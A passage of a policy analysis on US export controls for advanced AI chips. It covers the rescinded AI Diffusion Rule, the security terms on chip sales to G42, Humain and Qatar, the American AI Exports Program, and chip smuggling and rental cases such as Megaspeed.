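When the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that the agency also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something much simpler.

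These reasons partly support the spreading argument's premise that exporters drop conditions to keep a sale, since officials worried about relations with buyers and about American dominance in AI. But their complaint that the rule was too complicated could apply even without a rival. The department also dropped the caps and the security duties together, so its announcement does not show that competition made the duties themselves unacceptable.

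BIS did not issue the promised replacement. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reported that a Semiconductor Industry Association official complained of regulatory uncertainty in June 2025. Some companies had heard that they could still use the exceptions in a rule that BIS planned to rescind. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. An earlier government notice had described the planned rule as a "more streamlined framework" for the secure deployment of American AI abroad.

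The Diffusion Rule remained law even though the Commerce Department had decided not to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed this in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the blanket decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule because the government has five years to bring a case.

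Non-enforcement also weakened a separate measure against diversion. In January 2025, BIS had told chip manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to presume that advanced chips they made for customers needed an export license unless they had completed certain checks. A Chinese front company had earlier obtained chips from TSMC for Huawei. In a July 2026 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that this presumption depended on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. She argued that once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, manufacturers could again export chips for unvetted intermediaries in third countries.

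Three days before Warren's letter, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked to increase the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and did not mention a replacement rule. S&P Global reports that he also expressed doubt about the value of more regulation. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone.

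BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that introduced its new controls on remote access. The rescission removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on closed weights and several license exceptions. It also appears to have removed the universal and national categories and their 19 paragraphs of duties, since BIS said the rescission covered the rule's other regulatory changes. BIS can still write similar duties into a particular license or agreement, but there is no longer a common list for foreign data centers.

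Morrison Foerster identifies two parts of the Diffusion Rule that survived. One is an exception that lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, manufacture or store them for approved markets. The other is the expansion of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which before 2025 covered foreign-made chips bound for certain groups of countries and now covers those bound for any country. BIS therefore still has the authority over Taiwanese-made chips that it would need to set worldwide conditions again.

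## The conditions on chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The US government has set its terms for chip sales to the Gulf one deal at a time. Gulf governments should be among the easier buyers to hold to conditions, since they want far more chips than Huawei can make and rely on the United States for much of their defense. The main Emirati buyer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

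### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

American lawmakers objected to G42's business with Chinese companies. G42 cut those ties in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The following year, the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the Emirates. CEPA, a US think tank, reports that the security requirements included G42 cutting its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. Microsoft and G42 also gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about the security of the technology. G42 used only Western hardware to build its Emirati data centers, to avoid a Chinese back door, and it bars Chinese nationals from working in them.

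According to CEPA, the Microsoft deal inspired the AI Diffusion Rule. Like the deal, the rule required data centers to end their dependence on Chinese equipment, so G42 had accepted one of the rule's hardest conditions before BIS wrote it. This weakened G42's position in later talks, because it could no longer easily threaten to return to Huawei. By October 2025, it also had few security upgrades left to advertise in Washington, because its procedures already met industry standards, Semafor reports.

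### The May 2025 framework

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The United States would help launch a 1-gigawatt data center, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, "while meeting robust US security standards", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The governments did not say which standards they meant. A working group would start to implement and monitor the plan within 30 days. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* adds that "a set of joint commitments" would protect the technology.

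According to CEPA, the full cluster could power 2.5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The Diffusion Rule's license quota for the whole country had been about 50,000 H200s.

In return, the Emirates offered to fund AI infrastructure in the United States that would be "at least as large and powerful as that in UAE", according to David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Sacks also said American cloud companies would own and operate most of the computing power in the cluster. That arrangement would itself have improved security, because an American operator can shut out a customer without asking G42. CEPA doubted that Washington could enforce stricter rules, because the responsible agency lacked staff and money.

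The first stage was Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site that G42 would build with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, expected 200 megawatts of it in 2026. But the first exports Washington approved under the new arrangement, in October 2025, were only for American companies such as Oracle, while G42 was still waiting for approval. Washington approved them only after the Emirates had agreed to invest in the United States.

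### The November 2025 approvals

On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 Blackwell chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that the department announced the sales before settling all the terms.

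The quantity, 35,000 chips, was small compared with the plans. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity takes about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill about 70 megawatts. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. Washington could use a small first order to see whether the buyers kept to the terms before approving more.

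The department did not publish the requirements. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute urged it to publish them, arguing that chipmakers and data center operators needed certainty and that all trusted partners should follow the same rules. Publication would also have let outsiders check whether Washington had waived any of them.

The U.S. Department of Commerce gave the best clue to the contents a year later, in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI, for Super Intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) The department said that the Qatari deal, "like prior deals with other countries in the region", had requirements on physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities. These security and usage conditions also help to prevent diversion, but the department mentioned no safety conditions.

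### G42's compliance system

More is public about how G42 protects American chips than about the terms it had to meet. The company keeps the chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it described in a press release carried by Medianet (2025) as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

Semafor gives the most detailed account. G42 physically separates the servers from every other system in the building, including the cameras and cooling, so that an attacker who breaks into a poorly protected cooling unit cannot use it to reach the chips. It encrypts the computing side to the US government standard FIPS 140-2 and screens customers, staff and visitors. It also monitors activity inside the data center in real time. A change in a customer's computing load could reveal that the customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

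G42 says its controls are "aligned with" the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalog of security measures. The Diffusion Rule would have required yearly outside assessments against FedRAMP High, which draws on that catalog. Following the principles is a weaker commitment than undergoing those assessments, and G42 has not published an outside assessment.

G42 also plans to verify the chips' location and track them cryptographically, according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. It would combine the results in a "common operating picture" that continuously shows how the chips are being used. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented". If American officials could see the same data as G42, they could learn of a breach without waiting for the company's reports.

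After the American and Emirati governments met in March 2026, the State Department said that the Regulated Technology Environment was "already operational" but that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also promised the Emirates continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

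Monitoring computing loads comes closest to a safety measure. It could alert G42 to a large training run, but not to what the finished model can do. G42 has not explained publicly what it would do after such an alert, or whether it would have to tell the US government.

### The July 2026 rule

Three months after that promise, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the most important Emirati buyers. Its July 2026 rule, which also upgraded the country's export status, names the exempt recipients in a new list. The list, as the Federal Register prints it, has three parts:

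- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

An exporter needs no license if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. The rule does not cap the number of chips, set a security standard for the data centers that receive them, or require G42 to keep its Regulated Technology Environment.

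Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally takes part in license reviews, has no stated role in these decisions. The Washington Institute, a think tank on the Middle East, had recommended that all the agencies concerned fully review chip exports to the region.

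BIS expected the whole rule, which also covers military and other goods, to eliminate about 50 license applications a year and save exporters $950 in paperwork. Each application had given the government a chance to attach conditions to a sale.

The approval of G42 and Core42 ends automatically on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explains in its introduction to the rule that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. But the note in the regulation that sets the end date does not mention ownership. Under a strict reading, the approval would end even if G42 had become American by that date, so BIS would still have to extend it.

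BIS does not define "U.S. companies", as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out. The term could mean companies that are registered in the United States, have their headquarters there, or have American owners. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS calls the American companies on its list "U.S.-headquartered", and its controls on Chinese companies depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. By that test, G42 would need a head office or a parent company in the United States, and selling shares to American investors would not be enough.

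According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised to turn G42 into an American company majority-owned by American investors. Eastmoney reported in *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) that in September 2026 G42 was in early talks to bring in an American company as majority shareholder and was also considering a new entity in the United States, but had not made a final decision.

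Washington could fine or prosecute an American parent company, but the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi, within reach of the Emirati government. If G42 misses the deadline, it can apply through the same 30-day procedure as any newcomer. The deadline is still Washington's strongest source of leverage under the rule, because Commerce could demand written security terms before renewing the approval.

### The dispute over the rule

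Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in Just Security that the United States gave up its conditions and got no new security commitments in return. G42 can now buy millions of chips and host leading models without the conditions in Commerce's licenses for earlier shipments, which included limits on Chinese companies' remote access to the data centers. They expect model weights to become harder to protect from theft, since the US government can see less of what happens at the data centers and has less authority over them. They found no visible Emirati concessions on relations with China or Russia.

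The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the rule in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) by citing the military partnership with the Emirates and the country's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology". In the rule itself, BIS praises the Emirati export control system and notes that the bureau has its own export control officer in the country.

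Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said that the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security and tried to correct commentary he considered "inaccurate", according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that the license requirement for companies headquartered in China still applies in the Emirates. Exporters also need a license if they know that the buyer will train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These restrictions allowed ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese customers until November 2026. That month, BIS limited the renting of compute to Chinese firms and required data centers to check who owns their customers,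 according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The critics are right about legal duties. Commerce defended the rule by citing commitments the UAE had already made. It said the UAE had "reaffirmed" its investment pledges, and the UAE's promise to prevent diversion dates back at least to the 2025 framework. Commerce's defense also focuses much more on the movement of chips than on the protection of model weights, and it does not address how the models behave.

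It is harder to say whether security at the sites has worsened. G42 built its compliance system to win licenses and still has a reason to maintain it, at least until April 2027. Morgan Lewis expects such systems to shape what Washington asks of other companies in the region. But if G42 relaxed its screening or customer monitoring, it would not obviously break the July rule.

BIS could have made the Regulated Technology Environment a condition of staying on the list. G42 said it already ran the system, so the requirement would have added little burden, and it is unlikely that the sale depended on omitting it.

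### Saudi Arabia and Qatar since the summer of 2026

Saudi Arabia is still in one of the country groups that require a license for advanced chips, and Humain has no exemption like G42's. Its projects have gone ahead anyway. In August 2026, a Humain data center with AMD chips began serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

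The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that in October Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. At the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to megawatts, 84 megawatts would power about 42,000 chips. That is more than the total approved in November 2025, so Humain or its customer probably needs further licenses. Washington therefore still has regular opportunities to set terms in Saudi Arabia, which it has given up with G42.

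Qatar's deal, which Commerce announced on November 23, 2026, also looks more like the earlier approvals than like the Emirati rule. The department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. Commerce says BIS will monitor compliance with the security requirements "on an ongoing basis", but the announcement does not describe those requirements in detail.

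Morgan Lewis had expected the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf states, but Washington still got Qatar to accept a cap and security requirements four months after the Emirates had avoided both. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that Washington can keep favoring the Emirates over Saudi Arabia and Israel, which will probably seek similar status.

### What changed the terms

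Chinese competition helps explain why the Trump administration wanted to sell. In 2025 Sacks said the Gulf deals would make American technology the global standard "before our competitors can catch up". After the July rule, Andrew Feldman, head of the American chipmaker Cerebras, told The Edge Singapore that it was good policy to keep countries that share American values "within our technology ecosystem". He also had a commercial interest, since G42 was his company's largest customer in 2025.

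It explains much less about why the terms eased. While G42 was waiting for licenses in 2025, it looked for alternatives from other American chipmakers, including AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, and built up computing capacity in the United States. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes the region's plans as a "huge bet on Nvidia". BIS did not mention a Chinese offer when it explained the July rule. If a rival offer had been decisive, Saudi Arabia should have done at least as well as the Emirates, because Huawei already had a cloud region in Riyadh.

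Investment had a clearer effect on the timing. The October 2025 licenses followed an Emirati agreement to invest in the United States, and Commerce reportedly approved G42's chips in November only after pressing the Emirates to keep their pledges. When BIS dropped the license requirement in July, it said the Emirates had reaffirmed their promise to match spending at home with spending on American data centers. But Qatar still got a cap, even though it had agreed in 2025 to an economic partnership that Washington valued at $1.2 trillion or more. Investment promises may have been necessary for a deal, but they did not guarantee license-free access.

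The war with Iran is the best explanation for the change between November 2025 and July 2026. American and Israeli strikes began in February, and BIS credited the Emirates with a "key role" in the operation. The July rule also eased exports of military equipment and lifted limits on support for Emirati drone programs, which competition over data centers would not easily explain. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the decision to the country's growing importance to American strategy on Iran. Iran's attacks on data centers in the Emirates also made the country a less attractive place to build, which gave Washington a reason to help a partner whose AI plans were in trouble.

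Lobbying and private business ties may have contributed too. Sheikh Tahnoon and G42's executives travelled repeatedly to Washington in 2025. According to Just Security, the November approvals came after the sheikh bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff.

In July BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency from that same company for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The sequence of events makes it fair to suspect that the payments changed the rule, but doesn't prove it.

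The Gulf deals therefore support only part of the spreading argument. Washington dropped conditions, and powerful chips can now reach G42 with fewer enforceable protections, but there is little sign that a Chinese offer forced the change. The deals support the first premise of the conditions argument, since G42 gave up Chinese suppliers to get American technology and Qatar accepted terms as late as November 2026. They give weaker support to the idea that the exporter can see and punish breaches. The Emirates were valuable to Washington for reasons unrelated to AI, and Washington rewarded them by giving up some of its power to supervise the chips.

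## What the American AI Exports Program asks of its export packages

The American AI Exports Program lets Washington influence AI sales by offering companies help, whereas licensing rules make it illegal to sell without a required license. Under the program, diplomats recommend a company's products to foreign governments, and the company gets faster license reviews and introductions to federal lenders. Officials can ask for security measures in return and withhold the help from a company that refuses, but that company may still make the sale on its own.

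Offering help is a weaker way to set security terms than requiring licenses, but the government can use it in more places. Since November 2026, exporters have been able to send advanced chips to most countries without a license, as long as the deal doesn't involve a Chinese parent company or large amounts of compute for Chinese customers. Washington now has few ways besides help to set security terms for a data center in Poland or Kenya. Faster licensing is worth little in those countries, so any terms would have to depend on diplomatic support and money.

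### The executive order and the finance behind it

In Executive Order 14320, President Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the program and told it to invite groups of companies (consortia) to propose packages covering every layer of the AI stack. Applicants must name the countries they want to sell to and explain who would build, own and operate the data centers. They must also list the federal support they want and comply with export controls.

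The order requires three agencies to support the chosen packages with their financing tools "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees loans from private banks. The US International Development Finance Corporation invests in projects abroad and insures them against political risks, such as seizure by the host government. The Trade and Development Agency pays for technical assistance and feasibility studies.

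A loan is probably the best of these forms of help to attach an export condition to, because it lasts for years. The lender can pay it out in stages and stop if the borrower breaks the agreement. Both federal lenders have long required projects to meet environmental standards, and they could also require data centers to meet security standards, though the order contains no instruction to do so.

Trump's order also requires the State Department to analyze foreign "regulatory measures that may impede the competitiveness" of American products and to support "pro-innovation" regulation in partner countries. The order doesn't mention safety laws, but this work could undermine safety rules in the buyer's own country. If a country required tests of imported models, for example, American diplomats could treat the requirement as a trade barrier.

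### Who may take part and what they must offer

Commerce's export promotion agency set the detailed terms in April 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers a full package without needing to have found a buyer. Its package must cover five layers:

1. Hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services
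2. Systems for preparing and labeling data
3. AI models and systems
4. Security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or defense

A customer can still buy some of the layers without the rest. The consortium needs a lead company, or "anchor member", that has its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. The largest supplier in each layer must also be a member.

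Most of the eligibility rules concern nationality. Companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. Commerce presumes that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States. A model's owner must also be at least 51% American, except that an American company can build a package around a foreign open-weight model if it handles the deployment, security and support. It could use a French open-weight model, for example, but not one from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

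In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the models or the largest share of the hardware. The International Trade Administration calls such companies National Champion Enterprises and allows them only in packages for their home countries. This should make the American offer more attractive to governments that want their own AI industry. When the Department of Commerce (2026) opened the call, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke of sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world". Including these companies' models could also make safety harder to oversee, because the US government would be promoting models whose developers answer to another government.

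### What the call asks about security and safety

The call asks something about three of the four kinds of export condition, mostly in the form of descriptions that the applicant writes.

| Kind of condition | What applicants must provide | What the call leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-diversion | Compliance with export law, a description of their compliance program, and no partners from countries of concern | Whether anyone checks where the chips are after delivery |
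| Security | A description of their privacy and security measures and the standards these would meet | How strong the protection must be and who verifies it |
| Usage | Any uses or users that might raise export control or other national security issues | Who the customers are, if the consortium doesn't know yet |
| Safety | Nothing specific | Model tests, safeguards and reports of misuse |

A package's security measures must comply with American cybersecurity standards "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market". Commerce will consider how well they fit two documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing risk. Special Publication 800-53B sorts NIST's catalog of security measures into three levels, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. The call doesn't specify which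 level a package must reach. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required large data centers to meet a standard based on the highest level and pass an outside assessment every year.

The call doesn't require applicants to test models for dangerous abilities, keep safeguards switched on or watch for misuse abroad. The closest wording is in Commerce's list of considerations for judging proposals, which includes "end-use, end-user, cybersecurity, and other risk-mitigation considerations". An official could stretch "other risk-mitigation" to cover the risk that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but applicants don't have to submit any evidence about that risk. The order's own phrase, "measures to ensure the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems", most naturally means protecting models from attackers rather than preventing the harm models could do to other people.

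Commerce and the other departments it consults judge whether each package serves the national interest. They use no fixed scoring formula and set no limit on the number of packages. Since they designate every proposal that passes, a consortium gains little by offering better security than its competitors. Companies would have had a reason to compete on security if the program had limited the number of packages or offered larger loans for better-protected sites.

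The call also includes few rules for what happens after designation. If Commerce learns that less than 51% of the hardware is American, it may ask the consortium for adjustments. The call has no equivalent provision for a package whose security turns out worse than promised, and it doesn't require regular reports or inspections. But designation doesn't guarantee a loan, a license or diplomatic support for any particular sale. Officials can still ask for stricter terms once there is a buyer, and a license or loan agreement could make those terms binding.

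Applicants must identify their foreign competitors in each market, and Commerce generally favors proposals where the buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, such as China. Exporters have the least room to impose conditions in those markets. Federal loans make the American offer more valuable, but the call for proposals does not require companies to use any of that gain for security or safety, so they can use it to win the sale or raise their prices.

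### The packages chosen in November 2026

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16 Commerce designated the first 33 packages and began calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program. The 33 consortia have only 19 anchor companies because several companies lead more than one. The anchor companies include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

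Salesforce, an American business software company, leads another consortium. Its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud, on US infrastructure, and offers AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other developers, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The public description covers the products and Salesforce's experience with governments, but includes no security duties for the buyer.

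The full list could include packages with very different risks. A consortium that sells servers to a local company gives up far more control than one that sells cloud software, yet the call sets the same security requirements for both. Commerce could have set stricter requirements for packages that give a buyer large numbers of chips or a copy of a model's weights.

The Department of Commerce was due to open a second route on November 30, for "on-demand" consortia that form around a specific sale. These groups don't have to offer the full stack, only the layers "required for that particular deal", according to the department's *AI Consortia* page. If officials don't count security as a required layer, a consortium could get federal help to sell chips without protecting the models that will run on them. But because an on-demand application starts from a particular export opportunity, officials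 will know much more about the likely customer than they do when they approve a pre-set package, and could set terms to match.

### Proposals for stronger terms

The call is less strict than the "U.S.-approved security requirements" in the AI Action Plan, which IAPS quotes. Applicants choose their own security measures, and Commerce decides whether those measures are good enough. This accommodates different kinds of products, but a buyer can't tell from a package's inclusion on the list how well it protects a model.

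Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the program for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Some of the companies chosen since then are already well established abroad. Salesforce, for example, told Stan that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

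Their criticism also strengthens the case for conditions. Suppose a company would sell a data center without any help, and a federal loan would be worth $20 million to it. If the loan has no conditions, the public gains nothing from it. If the lender requires security measures that cost $15 million, the company will still take the loan, and the data center will be better protected. If the measures cost $25 million, the company will refuse the loan but still make the sale, so Huawei does not win the contract in any of these cases.

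The America First Policy Institute's proposals would suit this approach. The $75 billion it wants federal lenders to reserve for AI exports would pay for 75 projects as expensive as Egypt's planned data center. Lenders could require the location and identity checks the institute proposes in every loan agreement, including those for countries where the chips need no license.

Commerce could also favor packages in which an American cloud company runs the data center. Applicants already have to say who will own and operate the site, but the call includes no preference. An American operator would keep the power to shut out customers, but some buyers want a local company to have that power. A larger loan might persuade them, though probably not a government that is buying its own data center so that no foreign company can switch it off.

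These measures would do more to keep China out than to make models safe. A safety term could require developers to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before it goes on the list, and to show the buyer the results. Developers of hosted models could also be required to keep their filters on and report serious misuse. The leading American developers already do much of this, so the added cost should be small. For open-weight models, testing before release would be the most useful requirement, since the developer cannot maintain safeguards on copies that other people run.

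### Would stricter terms help Chinese rivals?

The main objection is that more terms would slow American sales and leave the market to China. Kody McKinley describes Gulf buyers who disliked the risk of delay, which supports part of this objection. A package that meets every security standard but arrives after Huawei has built the data center would also defeat the purpose of Trump's order.

But the program has been slow even without strict terms. Commerce planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. Even a consortium that applied on the last day should therefore have had an answer by late September, but the first designations came in mid-November. Clear security requirements could save time if officials no longer had to judge each applicant's chosen measures separately. Yearly inspections would add work, but only after the sale.

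The risk of losing a customer depends on what the package contains, because Chinese companies can offer free models but not enough chips for a very large data center. Commerce could therefore put strict terms on loans for large data centers and ask little of companies that sell only software.

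## Diverted chips, remote access and the enforcement of conditions

A condition in a license or a loan agreement does little unless the exporter can detect a breach and penalize the buyer. The conditions argument depends on both. The trade in AI chips is the best test of whether exporters can do this, because the United States has tried since October 2022 to keep its most advanced chips from Chinese companies, and chips are physical objects that someone can count.

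### Smuggling and renting

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes the two main ways Chinese companies get restricted chips. One is smuggling, in which someone buys chips for use in a permitted country and illegally ships them to China. The other is remote access, in which the chips stay in a country such as Malaysia and the Chinese company rents their computing power over a network. Until November 2026, remote access was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

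Inspectors can count the servers in a Malaysian data center to find out whether any are missing, but the count won't show who is using them. Remote access is easier to stop than smuggling is to reverse, because a data center can cut off a renter at once, while nobody can recall a smuggled chip.

Neither smuggling chips nor renting them remotely subjects a developer's models to any conditions. A Chinese developer can train a model on these chips and publish the weights, and countries that adopt it have less need for an American one. Access to the chips therefore improves the rival offer and leaves the United States less able to set terms elsewhere.

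### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and legally rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It may also have diverted chips illegally. It spent at least $4.6 billion on at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to reports that Grunewald cites. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000.

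Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

A later count can't show where the chips were during the first audit. It is also odd for a company that rents out computing power to leave expensive servers in a warehouse. There may be an innocent reason, though. A photograph in Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) shows that Megaspeed was still building a large data center in Malaysia in October 2026.

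*Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a late-November Bloomberg report on regulatory filings that link Megaspeed to a data center campus in China with smuggled Nvidia chips. Some of those chips reportedly belong to a company controlled by a former majority owner of Megaspeed. The Justice Department has taken over the investigation from the Commerce Department.

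Even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia, it is unclear whether suppliers could legally sell them to Megaspeed without a license. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that suppliers have needed a license since 2023 for any buyer with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and that BIS restated this in May 2026. The law depends on where a company really has its headquarters. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and were told that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Megaspeed bought chips for more than two years before Nvidia audited it.

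### Other cases and the size of the leak

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case. Grunewald points out that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing the order with those figures would have given reason to doubt it before the servers shipped.

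In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Chinese financing filings suggest that Moonshot, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings, but if they are accurate, smuggled chips have helped build or run models that anyone can download.

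Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. He estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale there in December 2025. Megaspeed alone bought more than three times as many Nvidia chips. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that one Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, but Grunewald says it is unclear how many of these were among the chips Megaspeed itself bought.

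Nobody has an official count of smuggled chips, so estimates rely on import records, filings, court cases and insiders' accounts. Some of these sources may count the same chips twice, and all of them miss smugglers who haven't been caught. The high estimates come partly from interested parties. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites the investment firm Culper Research, which alleges that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. Culper is a short seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls.

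The "almost half" figure also includes chips that Chinese companies rented legally, so it doesn't measure lawbreaking. Tighter enforcement of the old rules would have reduced only the smuggling, and Washington had to change the rules to restrict the rentals.

### Nvidia's reasons to look away

Grunewald writes that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear business use for. The seller is usually the first to see such an order and earns the most by accepting it.

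Nvidia had some controls, including a "block list" of customers. But it sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after putting the company on that list, according to reporting that Deutscher cites. Unless the list meant something much narrower than its name suggests, ignorance can't explain those sales. Nvidia had also publicly endorsed Megaspeed by making it an official cloud partner. While the Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the officials in charge to ask what was going on.

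In 2025, while lobbying to sell more chips to China, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On December 1, 2026, he told a closed congressional hearing that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, who attended. Huang maintained that, to his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

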